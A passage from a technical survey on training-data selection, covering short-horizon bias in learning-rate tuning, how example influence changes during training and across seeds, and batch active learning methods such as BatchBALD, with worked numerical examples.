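A related problem arises in meta-optimization, where a program tunes learning rates automatically. The program trains a model for some number of steps, measures the loss, adjusts the learning rate to reduce that loss, and repeats. It may need thousands of repetitions, so each trial is usually much shorter than a real training run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that short trials lead the program to choose learning rates that are far too small for long runs, which they call short-horizon bias.

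Their analysis uses a noisy quadratic model. The true loss is a bowl with curvature hᵢ in direction i and its minimum at zero. At each step, the optimizer receives the gradient of a bowl with the right shape but a randomly shifted minimum, which imitates the randomness of training batches. The shift in direction i has variance σᵢ². If Aᵢ is the expected squared distance from the true minimum in that direction, a step with learning rate α and no momentum changes it to

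Aᵢ′ = (1 − αhᵢ)² Aᵢ + α² hᵢ² σᵢ²

The expected loss is ½ Σᵢ hᵢ(Aᵢ + σᵢ²). The first term, Aᵢ, shrinks as the model approaches the minimum, and the second, σᵢ², is the error that noise adds. A greedy learning rate is the value of α that minimizes this loss after one step.

In a single direction, the greedy rate is A/(h(A + σ²)), and Wu and colleagues prove that choosing it at every step also gives the lowest loss at the end. This is because A alone describes the situation, and a smaller A is always a better starting point for the next step. The argument extends to many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise.

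Without noise, greedy choices are also optimal even on an unevenly curved bowl, as long as they set both the learning rate and the momentum (the fraction of the previous step carried into the next). Wu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these choices reproduce conjugate gradient, a classical method that, at every step, reaches the lowest loss available to any gradient-based optimizer. Choosing greedily therefore doesn't lead to a higher loss later in the run.

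With both noise and uneven curvature, the greedy rule has to trade one direction against another. Suppose the curvatures are those from the A and B example and the noise variance is 1/h in each direction, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Parameter a has stopped improving and fluctuates around its minimum. Its expected squared distance from the minimum is 0.1, which a learning rate of 0.1 would maintain. Parameter b is still at 5. The table compares keeping the learning rate at 0.1 with halving it, and omits the constant part of the loss that no learning rate can remove.

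| Learning rate | Loss from a after 1 step | Loss from b after 1 step | Total after 1 step | Loss from b after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 1.225 | 1.725 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.250 | 1.238 | 1.488 | 0.46 |

Halving the learning rate looks better after one step because it reduces the fluctuations in a. But b then moves half as fast, and after 100 steps almost three times as much of its loss remains. The run with the higher rate can still reduce the fluctuations in a by lowering its learning rate for a few steps at the end, but the other run has no equally quick way to make up the lost progress in b.

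Wu and colleagues measured the cost on a bowl with 1,000 directions. They compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum over 250 steps:

| Schedule | Expected loss after 250 steps |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the loss at step 250 | 4.25 |
| Best fixed values | 42.19 |
| Greedy | 63.86 |

The greedy schedule did worse than leaving the settings unchanged. It lowered the learning rate very early, which quickly reduced the loss in the steepest directions but barely reduced it in the flat ones. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and only then lowered the rate. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment without the noise, the greedy and optimised schedules matched.

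The same bias appeared in a small neural network trained to read MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A program tuned the starting learning rate and how quickly it decayed, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best decay exponent for the 100-step horizon was over a hundred times the best one for 20,000 steps. Schedules tuned for short horizons gave lower loss early in training, but those tuned for longer horizons later overtook them. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for the full run. Test error differed less, but the schedules tuned for 100 and 1,000 steps were still noticeably worse.

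When Wu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, it quickly became tiny. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise from these trials, but the learning rate then became so large that training was unstable. This happened because the trials no longer accounted for the different batches at each step of real training.

### Does the same bias affect the choice of data?

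The A and B example resembles short-horizon bias in that a one-step measure ranks a quick gain in a steep direction above slow progress in a flat one, even though later training could make the quick gain at any time. But the two involve different decisions. A learning rate applies to every direction at once, so choosing it greedily reduces noise in a but slows progress in b. A data score compares pushes in different directions, and the ranking of A and B reverses even with a fixed learning rate and no noise.

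Wu and colleagues' noiseless result holds because the greedy rule controls both the learning rate and the momentum, so it doesn't mean that greedy choices are safe whenever gradients are exact. If the rule controls only the learning rate on the noiseless bowl from the A and B example, where the initial loss is 6.25, its first choice is about 0.10025. This reduces the loss to 1.22509, very slightly better than the 1.22513 from a rate of exactly 0.1. A second greedy step leaves a loss of 0.240, whereas following the 0.1 step with a rate of 10 brings the loss to zero. If the greedy rule could set the momentum too, it would also reach zero on the second step.

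The choice that lowers the loss most in one step can lead to a higher loss later, even when there is no noise and the optimizer uses information from its previous step. *Adaptive Gradient Geometry with Memory* (Pepa, Marashli and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example on a three-dimensional bowl. Its optimizer can follow the ordinary gradient or only the signs of the gradient's entries, and it corrects either direction using the direction of the previous step. Starting from a loss of 9.25, one step in the sign direction lowers the loss to 0.14, while one step in the gradient direction lowers it only to 0.99. But after each run takes the better of its two options for the second step, the run that started with the sign direction has about 4.2 times the loss of the other.

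When one coordinate of the starting point varied, the one-step comparison picked the wrong first direction over nearly four-fifths of the range. The first step changes both the position and the remembered direction, and a one-step comparison ignores how these affect the next step. Adam also carries running averages from step to step, so an example can influence later updates through those averages as well as through the parameters. The plain-gradient formula leaves out the influence through the averages.

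*Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct counterexample for data. It studies data mixing, in which a developer assigns weights to whole sources of training data instead of scoring single examples. The model in the counterexample has one parameter, θ. The first source has the loss θ²/2, the second has (θ − 1)²/2, and the target loss is θ²/2, so the best mix puts all the weight on the first source.

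If training starts at θ = −10, the target gradient is −10, and the two sources have gradients of −10 and −11. Their dot products with the target gradient are 100 and 110, so single-step influence ranks the second source higher. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on the second source alone gives a lower target loss than training on the first alone for the first 28 steps. From step 29 on, the first source is better, because the second moves θ past zero and towards 1.

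Das and colleagues prove that if training starts far enough from the minimum, updating the source weights after every step moves nearly all the weight to the wrong source. The updates begin to favor the first source only after θ has passed zero, when that source has almost no weight left. With a horizon that grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, the weights get as close as desired to the correct values.

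This example has no noise, and both sources have the same curvature, so a one-step score can misrank data without the two conditions that Wu and colleagues identify for learning rates. It is enough that two sources initially push the model in the same direction but lead it to different endpoints. This might happen with blanket refusals in safety fine-tuning. Suppose a model answers almost every dangerous request, and the target set contains both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Training on curt refusals to everything could reduce the target loss fastest at first, but later make the model refuse the harmless requests too.

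### The cost of a longer horizon

Measuring over the whole run removes short-horizon bias, but it doesn't always give better results. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, tested this on hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate and momentum. One method adjusted the settings every 10 steps during a single run, using exact derivatives over the previous 5 steps. Another used derivatives over the entire run and restarted training after each adjustment. The table gives average test errors over many random starting settings. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images, and the other datasets are small prediction tasks.

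| Dataset | Training steps | 5-step horizon | Full horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Energy | 200 | 30 | 14 |
| Kin8nm (error × 1,000) | 200 | 52 | 32 |
| UCI Power | 200 | 100 | 49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| UCI Energy | 4,000 | 0.93 | 5.2 |

On the three small datasets with 200-step runs, using the full horizon clearly helped, though it needed 30 complete training runs instead of one. On Fashion-MNIST, 50 such runs brought no improvement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the small datasets are closer to the simple bowl in Wu and colleagues' analysis, while on Fashion-MNIST the optimizer can still get stuck in places of similar quality even after the bias is gone. In a separate test on longer Fashion-MNIST runs, a 200-step horizon with fewer adjustments didn't help either.

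The last row of the table is the most surprising, because the full horizon made the results much worse on a dataset where it had helped before. Clarke and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of adjustments. In the 4,000-step runs, the full-horizon version made only 30, while the short-horizon version made 400. The many slightly biased adjustments did more good than the few accurate ones, even though the accurate ones used about 30 times as much computation.

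Das and colleagues analyse the same trade-off for data weights. For a fixed total of N training steps, a longer horizon makes each weight update more accurate but allows fewer updates. If every source has a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards in every direction, the best horizon grows in proportion to log N with exact gradients and to √(N log N) with noisy ones. Ignoring constants, raising N from 1,000 to 10,000 increases log N from about 7 to 9 and √(N log N) from about 83 to 303. The best horizon is therefore much longer with noisy gradients, though still only a fraction of the run. Language models don't have strongly convex losses, so developers couldn't use this result directly to choose a horizon.

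The gains from extra length can level off even when it doesn't reduce the number of updates. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) uses three shorter runs to choose the length of the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Extending those runs from 20,000 to 64,000 steps did not steadily improve the choice for runs of 128,000 steps, and most of the change came while the three runs were still short.

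Another option, persistent evolution strategies, works in short segments without the bias. Researchers use this method to train learned optimizers, whose update rules are themselves the product of training. It makes small random changes to the update rule and measures their effect on the loss over a short segment. According to *Celo2* (2026), it then continues the same training run in the next segment and keeps a running total of the changes. Without that total, the estimates would miss the effects of earlier changes on later training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) combines the method with horizons that grow as the optimizer improves. Scoring a data pool this way would be harder, because each example would need its own weight. With hundreds of thousands of weights changing at random, the estimate for any one example would probably be very noisy.

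## Does an example's influence stay the same throughout training?

The same example can help a model at one stage of training and harm it at another, so a score computed at one checkpoint may be wrong at the next. The multi-step formula gives the later effect of using an example at a given step, but that effect also depends on the step chosen. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive when influence should change size or sign, and test their predictions by retraining small networks. Rankings seem to change slowly during fine-tuning, which is shorter than pretraining and starts from a trained model, but still enough to affect which examples a developer selects.

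### Influence as a covariance of losses

Classical influence functions assume a model at a minimum of its loss, which makes them a poor tool for comparing checkpoints partway through training. Lee and colleagues use the Bayesian influence function (BIF) instead, with an estimation method from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). The BIF considers many parameter settings around a checkpoint. A probability distribution over these settings, the posterior, favours those with low training loss. The influence of example zᵢ on example zⱼ is

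BIF(zᵢ, zⱼ) = −Cov(ℓ(zᵢ;θ), ℓ(zⱼ;θ))

where θ varies according to the posterior. The covariance is positive if settings with a low loss on zᵢ also tend to have a low loss on zⱼ. Giving zᵢ a little more weight in training shifts the posterior towards settings that predict it well, which in this case lowers the average loss on zⱼ too. A negative BIF therefore means that zᵢ helps with zⱼ, the opposite of the sign convention for single-step influence.

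To estimate the covariance, Lee and colleagues start at a checkpoint and take a few hundred training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. They record the loss on every example at each step. The method needs no inverse Hessian and works far from any minimum. Each query takes more computation than classical approximations do, so the method is better suited to studying a few examples at many checkpoints than a large pool of candidates.

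Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well, predicts that learning can happen in stages. The posterior first favours a simple solution, then moves abruptly to a more complex one that fits the data better. Partway through the move, both solutions have substantial probability. If the new solution's share is π, the covariance splits into

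Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = (1 − π) Cov_old + π Cov_new + π(1 − π) Δᵢ Δⱼ

Cov_old and Cov_new are the covariances within each phase, taken over the settings around that phase's solution. Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in average loss between the two phases. The last, between-phase term is zero before and after the transition and largest halfway through, when π is one half. It is also largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most in average loss.

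In an invented case, the within-phase covariance is always 0.01 and the new solution lowers the loss on zᵢ by 0.4. The table gives the BIF when the new solution also lowers the loss on zⱼ by 0.3, and when it raises that loss by 0.3.

| Share of the new solution | BIF if the loss on zⱼ falls | BIF if the loss on zⱼ rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | −0.021 | +0.001 |
| 0.5 | −0.040 | +0.020 |
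| 0.9 | −0.021 | +0.001 |
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

If both losses fall, zᵢ helps four times as much at the midpoint as before the transition. If the losses move in opposite directions, zᵢ hurts during the transition but helps before and after it. The sign of zᵢ's influence can also change permanently if the two within-phase covariances have different signs.

Ordinary training follows a single path through the parameters and doesn't sample from a posterior. Lee and colleagues call this the main gap in their theory, so its predictions depend on experiments for support.

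### How "dog" helps and then hurts "sparrow"

The paper's main test uses a two-layer network that learns the features of eight living things. The living things form a hierarchy of animals and plants, then mammals and birds among the animals, then single species such as dogs and cats. Over 10,000 epochs, the network learns the broad distinctions before the fine ones.

Early in training, the dog example helps the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals and the network is still learning how animals differ from plants. Later the network has to learn how mammals differ from birds, and the dog example starts to make its predictions about the sparrow worse. The network still represents the two animals in much the same way, so an update that teaches it a dog's features also makes it predict some of those features for the sparrow. The harm peaks when the network's representations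 of mammals and birds begin to separate. The same shift from help to harm happens between dog and cat, but later, because the network separates those two last.

Lee and colleagues checked these results by training the network without the dog and tracking the loss on every other example. The resulting curves resembled those from the BIF and from a mathematical derivation for this network. The agreement with the BIF looks slightly better than it should, because they displayed the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. This caveat doesn't apply to the derivation, which involved no sampling.

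They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in the run. Removing it raised the loss on the cat most around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most around epoch 6,000, close to the extremes of the BIF. A selection method that scored the dog by its effect on the cat would have kept it at epoch 3,000 and rejected it at epoch 6,000. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. They measured the loss only during each 100-epoch window, so the experiment tests how the dog's immediate influence changes, not how long the effect lasts.

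### The same changes in language models

Similar changes appeared in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the text and averaged the influence between groups. At the very start, training on opening delimiters, such as left brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but this influence became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart.

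Another group contained tokens that complete a sequence from earlier in the same text. Predicting such tokens is called induction. These tokens' influence on one another grew from about step 128 to about step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier research had found that the model's mechanism for induction strengthens and weakens at about the same times.

In the most useful experiment for data selection, Lee and colleagues changed the training itself. They trained a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps, keeping the starting parameters and data order the same across runs, and multiplied the weight of induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. Without extra weight, the model developed induction at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made induction develop sooner, as early as step 5,000. In the earliest windows, it delayed or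 prevented induction, even though these are the tokens that teach it. Each window had only one run, on a very small model, but the harm outlasted the window, so this experiment goes further than the brief removals of the dog.

Scores that add up effects over many checkpoints, such as TracIn, can hide these changes, as Lee and colleagues point out. If the dog first helps the sparrow and later harms it by the same amount, its total is zero, the same as for an irrelevant example. That total is still relevant if the developer must use one dataset throughout the run, but it doesn't show a developer who can change the data partway when to include the dog and when to leave it out.

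The most influential kinds of data also change during pre-training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores examples by how far their updates move the model towards its final parameters. Literature had more influence early in training, and science and technical text had more later. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. Among the most helpful 5% of the data, worked examples were most over-represented before the model could solve any test problems, and single arithmetic facts were while the skill was emerging.

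### When in a run examples matter most

Wang and colleagues measured how an example's influence on the final model depends on when it appears in training. Their data value embedding is the multi-step formula without its final target gradient. Apart from its sign, the embedding is the change in the final parameters that results from using an example at a given step. Its dot product with the final target gradient gives the multi-step influence, so a developer can compute the embeddings once and use them with any target set. The same example gets different embeddings at different steps. In a small image network, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the measured effects of leaving an example out of one epoch, and 0.68 with the effects of leaving it out of all epochs.

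When Pythia-410M was trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, the average influence of examples was very high in roughly the first 2,000 steps, fell and stayed low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end. Wang and colleagues explain that early gradients are large but shrink quickly, so later steps remove only part of the early examples' effect. After that, gradients stay at a similar size, and examples followed by more steps lose more of their influence. The scores are divided by the learning rate, which falls during most of the run, so the actual influence of late examples rises less than their scores do.

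Wang and colleagues used this pattern to decide when to select data. At each selection step, they drew twice as many candidates as they needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched those of held-out text. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 achieved 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. Developers can use this result to decide when selection is worth the computation. Because the scores are averages over whole batches, they can't show whether two particular examples swap ranks during training.

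### The same data in a different run

Even at the same stage of training, an example's influence can depend on the random seed. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) scored 1,000 handwritten digits in networks that differed only in their starting parameters or only in the order of the data. They compared the rankings and measured how much of the top 10% each pair of runs shared.

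| Score | Rank correlation, new starting parameters | Shared top 10%, new starting parameters | Rank correlation, new data order | Shared top 10%, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Classical influence function | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn, checkpoint version | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Gradient dot product, final model | 0.66 | 59% | 0.77 | 82% |

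Leave-one-out effects, the usual standard for judging other scores, had correlations near zero, probably because random variation hid the effect of removing one image. TracIn is much steadier, but a steady score can be wrong in the same way in every run. When K and Søgaard used the scores to find deliberately corrupted training examples, the steadiest methods performed worst. They recommend averaging scores over several model states, which improved every method's results on at least one of the datasets they tested.

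*MathaMAGICal* found that influence rankings that are accurate for one training run can fail to predict influence in another. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues computed influence by differentiating the target loss through every training step, then compared the scores with the results of retraining without 1% of the data. In four 100-step windows of a 152-million-parameter model's training, the median rank correlation was at least 0.86, and about 0.99 in three of them. Gradient dot products from a single checkpoint, tested on the same removals in several windows, had correlations near zero. But when the seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the scores from differentiating through training had correlations of only −0.01 to 0.09 between runs for the same blocks of text.

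This is a problem for selection because methods such as LESS score candidates in a warm-up run and use the scores in a separate training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, patterns for whole types of data were more reliable. Worked examples and arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks across runs. A developer might therefore trust scores more for choosing between types of data than between two similar examples.

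One response is to define influence over many possible training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how an example changes the whole distribution of results, since an example might make results more variable without changing their average. *f-INE* (2025) uses a statistical test that accounts for randomness in training. Its scores varied 64% less, relative to their average size, than LESS scores did across three seeds.

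### How far this applies to fine-tuning

Most of these experiments trained models from scratch. A model entering fine-tuning has already learned skills such as induction and has fewer steps in which to go through new stages. When Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 model on the Pile, influence no longer rose towards the end. It did rise when they trained the model for three epochs on WikiText-103, a smaller dataset, probably because the model overfitted. The pattern from pre-training is therefore an unreliable guide to when selection matters in fine-tuning.

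Gradient directions seem to settle quickly. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) describes a fine-tuning run of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, with a checkpoint every 10 steps. The directions changed substantially in the early steps and then stabilised, which supports using a short warm-up run before scoring examples.

In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested how well older candidate gradients reproduce LESS-style rankings later in training. They combined candidate gradients from one checkpoint with the target gradient from a later one, and compared the resulting scores with scores computed entirely at the later checkpoint. Between steps 80 and 120, the rank correlation was 0.952 to 0.991 across seven combinations of models, data and target sets. Even so, the older gradients missed 10% to 22% of the examples ranked in the top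 10% at the later checkpoint. The table shows the share of that top 10% that the older gradients recovered over several intervals, for one data sample from each model.

| Candidate gradients from step | Target gradient from step | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 63% | 86% |
| 40 | 120 | 60% | 77% |
| 80 | 120 | 86% | 89% |
| 80 | 160 | 74% | not measured |
| 80 | 320 | 69% | not measured |

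Scores can correlate highly over the whole pool even when they change a lot among the highest-scoring examples. For Qwen3 between steps 40 and 80, the overall correlation was 0.91, but it was only 0.64 among the 30% of candidates with the highest old scores. The pool was half mathematics problems and half general instructions, so some of the overall correlation may simply reflect differences between the two types. The comparison may also understate how much scores change, because it always used an up-to-date target gradient.

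Su and colleagues found that updating the gradients of the top 30% of examples was enough to recover the exact top 10% in all seven comparisons between steps 80 and 120. This corrects outdated scores, but the scores still measure an example's effect over only one training step. It also doesn't remove random variation between runs. Retraining on the same selected examples with different seeds changed accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 8.9 percentage points.

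The fine-tuning measurements used target sets covering mathematics and general knowledge. Influence on safety behaviour could be less stable, especially if a trait appears late in training. The curt refusals from the previous section might help at first and do harm later, just as the dog's effect on the sparrow changed. But this is an inference from the toy network, and none of the fine-tuning measurements tested it.

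## What is lost when examples are scored one at a time?

A developer could know the exact effect of each example on the final model and still choose a bad training set, because that effect depends on what else is in the set. Two examples that teach the same thing are worth less together than the sum of their separate scores, and two that depend on each other are worth more. Much of the theory about choosing sets comes from active learning, in which the developer has plenty of unlabelled data and decides which examples to pay an expert to label.

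*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) describes the usual active learning procedure. The model starts with a few labelled examples, and an acquisition function, which serves as the utility score, rates every unlabelled one. An expert labels the highest scorer, the developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. Retraining after every label is slow and wastes the expert's time, since a doctor who has labelled one MRI scan must wait for the new model before seeing the next. Developers therefore request labels in batches. The simplest way to fill a batch is top-k selection, which takes the k highest-scoring examples and counts every duplicate at full value.

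### Redundant examples

Suppose the pool contains two near-copies, d and d′, and an unrelated example e. Training on either copy alone is worth 6, training on both is also worth 6, and e adds 4 to any set without it. Top-k selection scores each example alone, so with a budget of two it takes both copies and gets 6. Greedy selection takes d and then recalculates. Now d′ would add nothing and e would add 4, so it takes e and gets 10.

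Greedy selection does not always find the best set, but a theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) limits how far it can fall short. The theorem requires that the value function F gives the empty set a value of zero, is monotone (adding an example never lowers the value) and is submodular (an example adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it). Greedy selection of k examples then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value possible with k examples.

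The proof is short. Let O be the best set of k examples and S the set that greedy selection has built so far. Adding all of O to S gives a set worth at least F(O), because F is monotone. If the members of O join S one at a time, submodularity means that each adds no more than it would have added to S directly, and the next greedy pick adds at least as much as any of them. The next pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap between F(S) and F(O). After k picks, the gap is at most

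(1 − 1/k)^k F(O) ≤ F(O)/e

With two picks, this guarantees 75% of the best value, and the figure falls towards 63% as k grows.

Top-k selection has a much weaker guarantee under the same conditions. It always includes the most valuable example, which must be worth at least 1/k as much as the best set, but the other picks may add nothing. If the pool with the forty calendar paraphrases also held forty unrelated lessons that each scored slightly lower, top-k selection with a budget of forty would get about a fortieth of the available value.

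### How batch methods avoid duplicates

BALD, a widely used acquisition function, estimates how much an example's label would reveal about the model's parameters:

I(y; θ | x) = H(y | x) − E_θ[H(y | x, θ)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the label y when the parameters θ are also uncertain, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. The score is high when many plausible versions of the model make confident but conflicting predictions.

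Developers who used BALD for batches added up the examples' scores, which counts shared information twice. Suppose the labels of two nearly identical images would each reveal the same one bit about the model's parameters, and the label of a different image would reveal 0.8 bits about something else. Adding scores favors the two similar images, which score 2 bits but together reveal only 1, over a pair with one of them and the different image, which would reveal 1.8. BatchBALD instead computes how much information all the labels in a batch provide together, and builds the batch greedily.

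BatchBALD inherits the 63% guarantee. Once the parameters are known, the labels are independent, so the joint information is the joint entropy of the labels minus a fixed amount for each example. Entropy has diminishing returns, and subtracting fixed amounts does not change that. The guarantee applies to information about the parameters and does not directly cover accuracy. It also assumes exact values, but BatchBALD has to estimate the joint entropy by sampling after roughly the first four images in a batch.

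Kirsch and colleagues tested both methods on handwritten digits. They made a training set with three slightly noisy versions of every image and requested ten labels at a time. BALD did worse than choosing images at random, while BatchBALD did well. BatchBALD also did better on the ordinary digits, where it needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD. BALD's performance fell sharply as the batches grew.

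Two other well-known methods measure similarity directly. Sener and Savarese's (2018) core-set method chooses images so that every image in the pool is close to a chosen one, as measured in the network's internal features. The greedy version repeatedly takes the image farthest from those already chosen, so it selects an exact copy only when nothing else is left. It guarantees that the largest distance from any image to its nearest chosen one is at most twice the smallest achievable. BADGE, by Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2020), is closer to the gradient scores used in fine-tuning. It computes each example's gradient as if the model's most likely label were correct, then samples examples with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest gradient already chosen. This favours large gradients that differ from one another. The 63% guarantee does not apply to BADGE, because it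 samples at random instead of greedily maximising a submodular function.

### Examples that are valuable only together

Greedy selection can fail badly when examples complement each other. Suppose we can select two of three examples. Examples a and b are each worth nothing alone but 10 together, while c is worth 1 and doesn't change the value of the others. Greedy selection takes c first, and then neither a nor b adds anything, so the total is 1 instead of 10. It would make the same choices if a and b were worth 1,000 together, so it can't be guaranteed to reach any fixed percentage of the best possible total.

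The function is still monotone, but it is not submodular, because b adds nothing to the empty set and 10 to the set containing a. The proof therefore fails at the step where the members of O join S one at a time. At the start, the best single pick adds 1, so under submodularity two picks could add at most 2, but a and b together add 10.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) names these problems in the related task of finding the group of observations with the largest joint influence on a result. Masking occurs when ranking observations individually would leave out a member of the best group. Greedy selection can also fail because it never drops an earlier pick. If that pick is in none of the best sets of the final size, greedy selection can't reach any of them. Here, greedy selection starts with c, the best single example, and so misses the best pair, which excludes c.

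Scoring all pairs would solve this case, but a pool of 270,000 examples has about 36 billion pairs, and a search over pairs would still miss three examples that are useful only together.

Complementarity can also arise in ordinary gradient training. In a hypothetical model, x measures how much the model over-refuses, and y measures how poorly it distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. The target loss is x² + y², and the model starts at x = 0 and y = 1. Training on a refusal of a dangerous request raises x by 0.6 and lowers y by 0.2. Training on a helpful answer to a harmless request lowers x by 0.6 and y by 0.2. A third example lowers y by 0.05 and leaves x unchanged.

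| Training examples | x | y | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Helpful answer | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal and helpful answer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Third example | 0 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0975 |
| Third example and refusal | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9225 | 0.0775 |

Used alone, the refusal teaches the distinction but also makes the model refuse too much, and the helpful answer has the opposite side effect. Used together, their side effects cancel. A developer who measured the actual effect of each example, as MATES does for a single step, would rank the third example first and miss the pair. Single-step influence would happen to choose the pair, because the loss is flat in x at the starting point. The first-order estimate therefore ignores the side effects and gives the refusal and the helpful answer 0.4 each, and the third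 example 0.1. The more accurate per-example score leads to a worse set here. GREATS's within-batch correction would also work, since it raises the score of an example whose side effects oppose those of an earlier pick.

If the steps were a tenth as long, the refusal and the helpful answer would each lower the loss by 0.036 alone, more than the third example's 0.010, and the measured ranking would be correct too. Interactions grow with the square of the step length, while first-order effects grow in proportion to it. Interactions are therefore likely to be minor within one small fine-tuning step, but they can become large when the changes from many steps add up, which is also when a single-step score is least useful.

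### When one more label changes nothing

Active learners often choose labels one at a time and see each answer before choosing the next. This avoids some redundancy, but information can have increasing returns. Suppose a company will adopt a new product only if it is more likely to succeed than fail. The product has a 20% chance of success, which would earn 1, and failure would cost 1. A test gives the right answer 70% of the time. One favourable result raises the chance of success to 37%, so the company still declines and a single test is worth nothing. Two favourable results raise it to 58%, and the company adopts. A rule that valued one test at a time would therefore never start testing, even though planning two tests is worth 0.026 on average and planning five is worth 0.081.

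*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces this observation to Radner and Stiglitz (1984) and explains it geometrically. With finitely many possible actions, each action is best over a region of beliefs. A small amount of information usually moves the belief within one region, so the decision doesn't change.

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied how to find the best of several alternatives with a limited number of noisy measurements. The value of measuring one alternative can follow an S-curve, with little gain at first, then faster gains, and finally diminishing returns. So if there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some and measure the rest more thoroughly than to spread the budget evenly.

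The S-curve is a problem for the knowledge gradient, a rule that always picks the measurement that would be most valuable if it were the last. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide to the research by Powell's group, describes a modified rule that scores each alternative by its average value per measurement, using the number of repeats that makes this average highest. In the product example, the average is zero for one test, 0.013 for two and 0.016 for five, so testing is worthwhile under the modified rule.

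The original rule has a good record in other conditions. According to the same guide, it finds the best alternative if the budget is unlimited, and it often did better than standard rules in experiments. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) also proves a bound on the rule's performance with a limited budget, but the proof assumes that the value of information has diminishing returns as results come in, which excludes the S-curve.

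*Uncertainty-aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier* (Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in a method that chooses the label with the largest expected reduction in classification error. Suppose a model gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat, and the next label would move this to 80% or 60% with equal probability. The model predicts "cat" in both cases. Its expected error is 30% before the label and averages 30% after it, so the label scores zero. A second label might then move 60% to 45% and correct a wrong prediction, but the one-step score doesn't count that possibility. If every label in the pool scores zero, the method can only choose at random, even though the classifier may still be far from the best one.

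In a simple test averaged over 1,000 runs, this method learned fastest at the start but became inefficient after about 100 labels, which suggests that some runs had got stuck. BALD was inefficient early on because it used many labels on points where the probabilities were uncertain but the predicted class was not, so labeling them couldn't improve the classifier.

Zhao and colleagues keep the one-step calculation but change the quantity to be reduced. Let K be the expected extra error at a point because the true model is unknown. Their method reduces the average of (1 − cK)K, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If every candidate model is certain about the cat image, K equals the expected error, and with c = 1 the quantity starts at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After the label it is 0.16 or 0.24, an average of 0.20, so the label now scores 0.01 instead of zero. They prove that the method converges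 to the best classifier, so a one-step score can work over a long run if it gives credit for partial progress. A small c keeps the fast start but may slow learning later on.

### Looking ahead in active search

Active search is a variant that aims to find as many members of a rare class as possible, such as compounds that bind to a disease target, within a fixed number of queries. Greedy search always checks the item most likely to be a member. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three items and two queries. Two of the items are linked, so either both are members or neither is, and there is a 40% chance that both are. The third item is independent and has a 50% chance of being a member.

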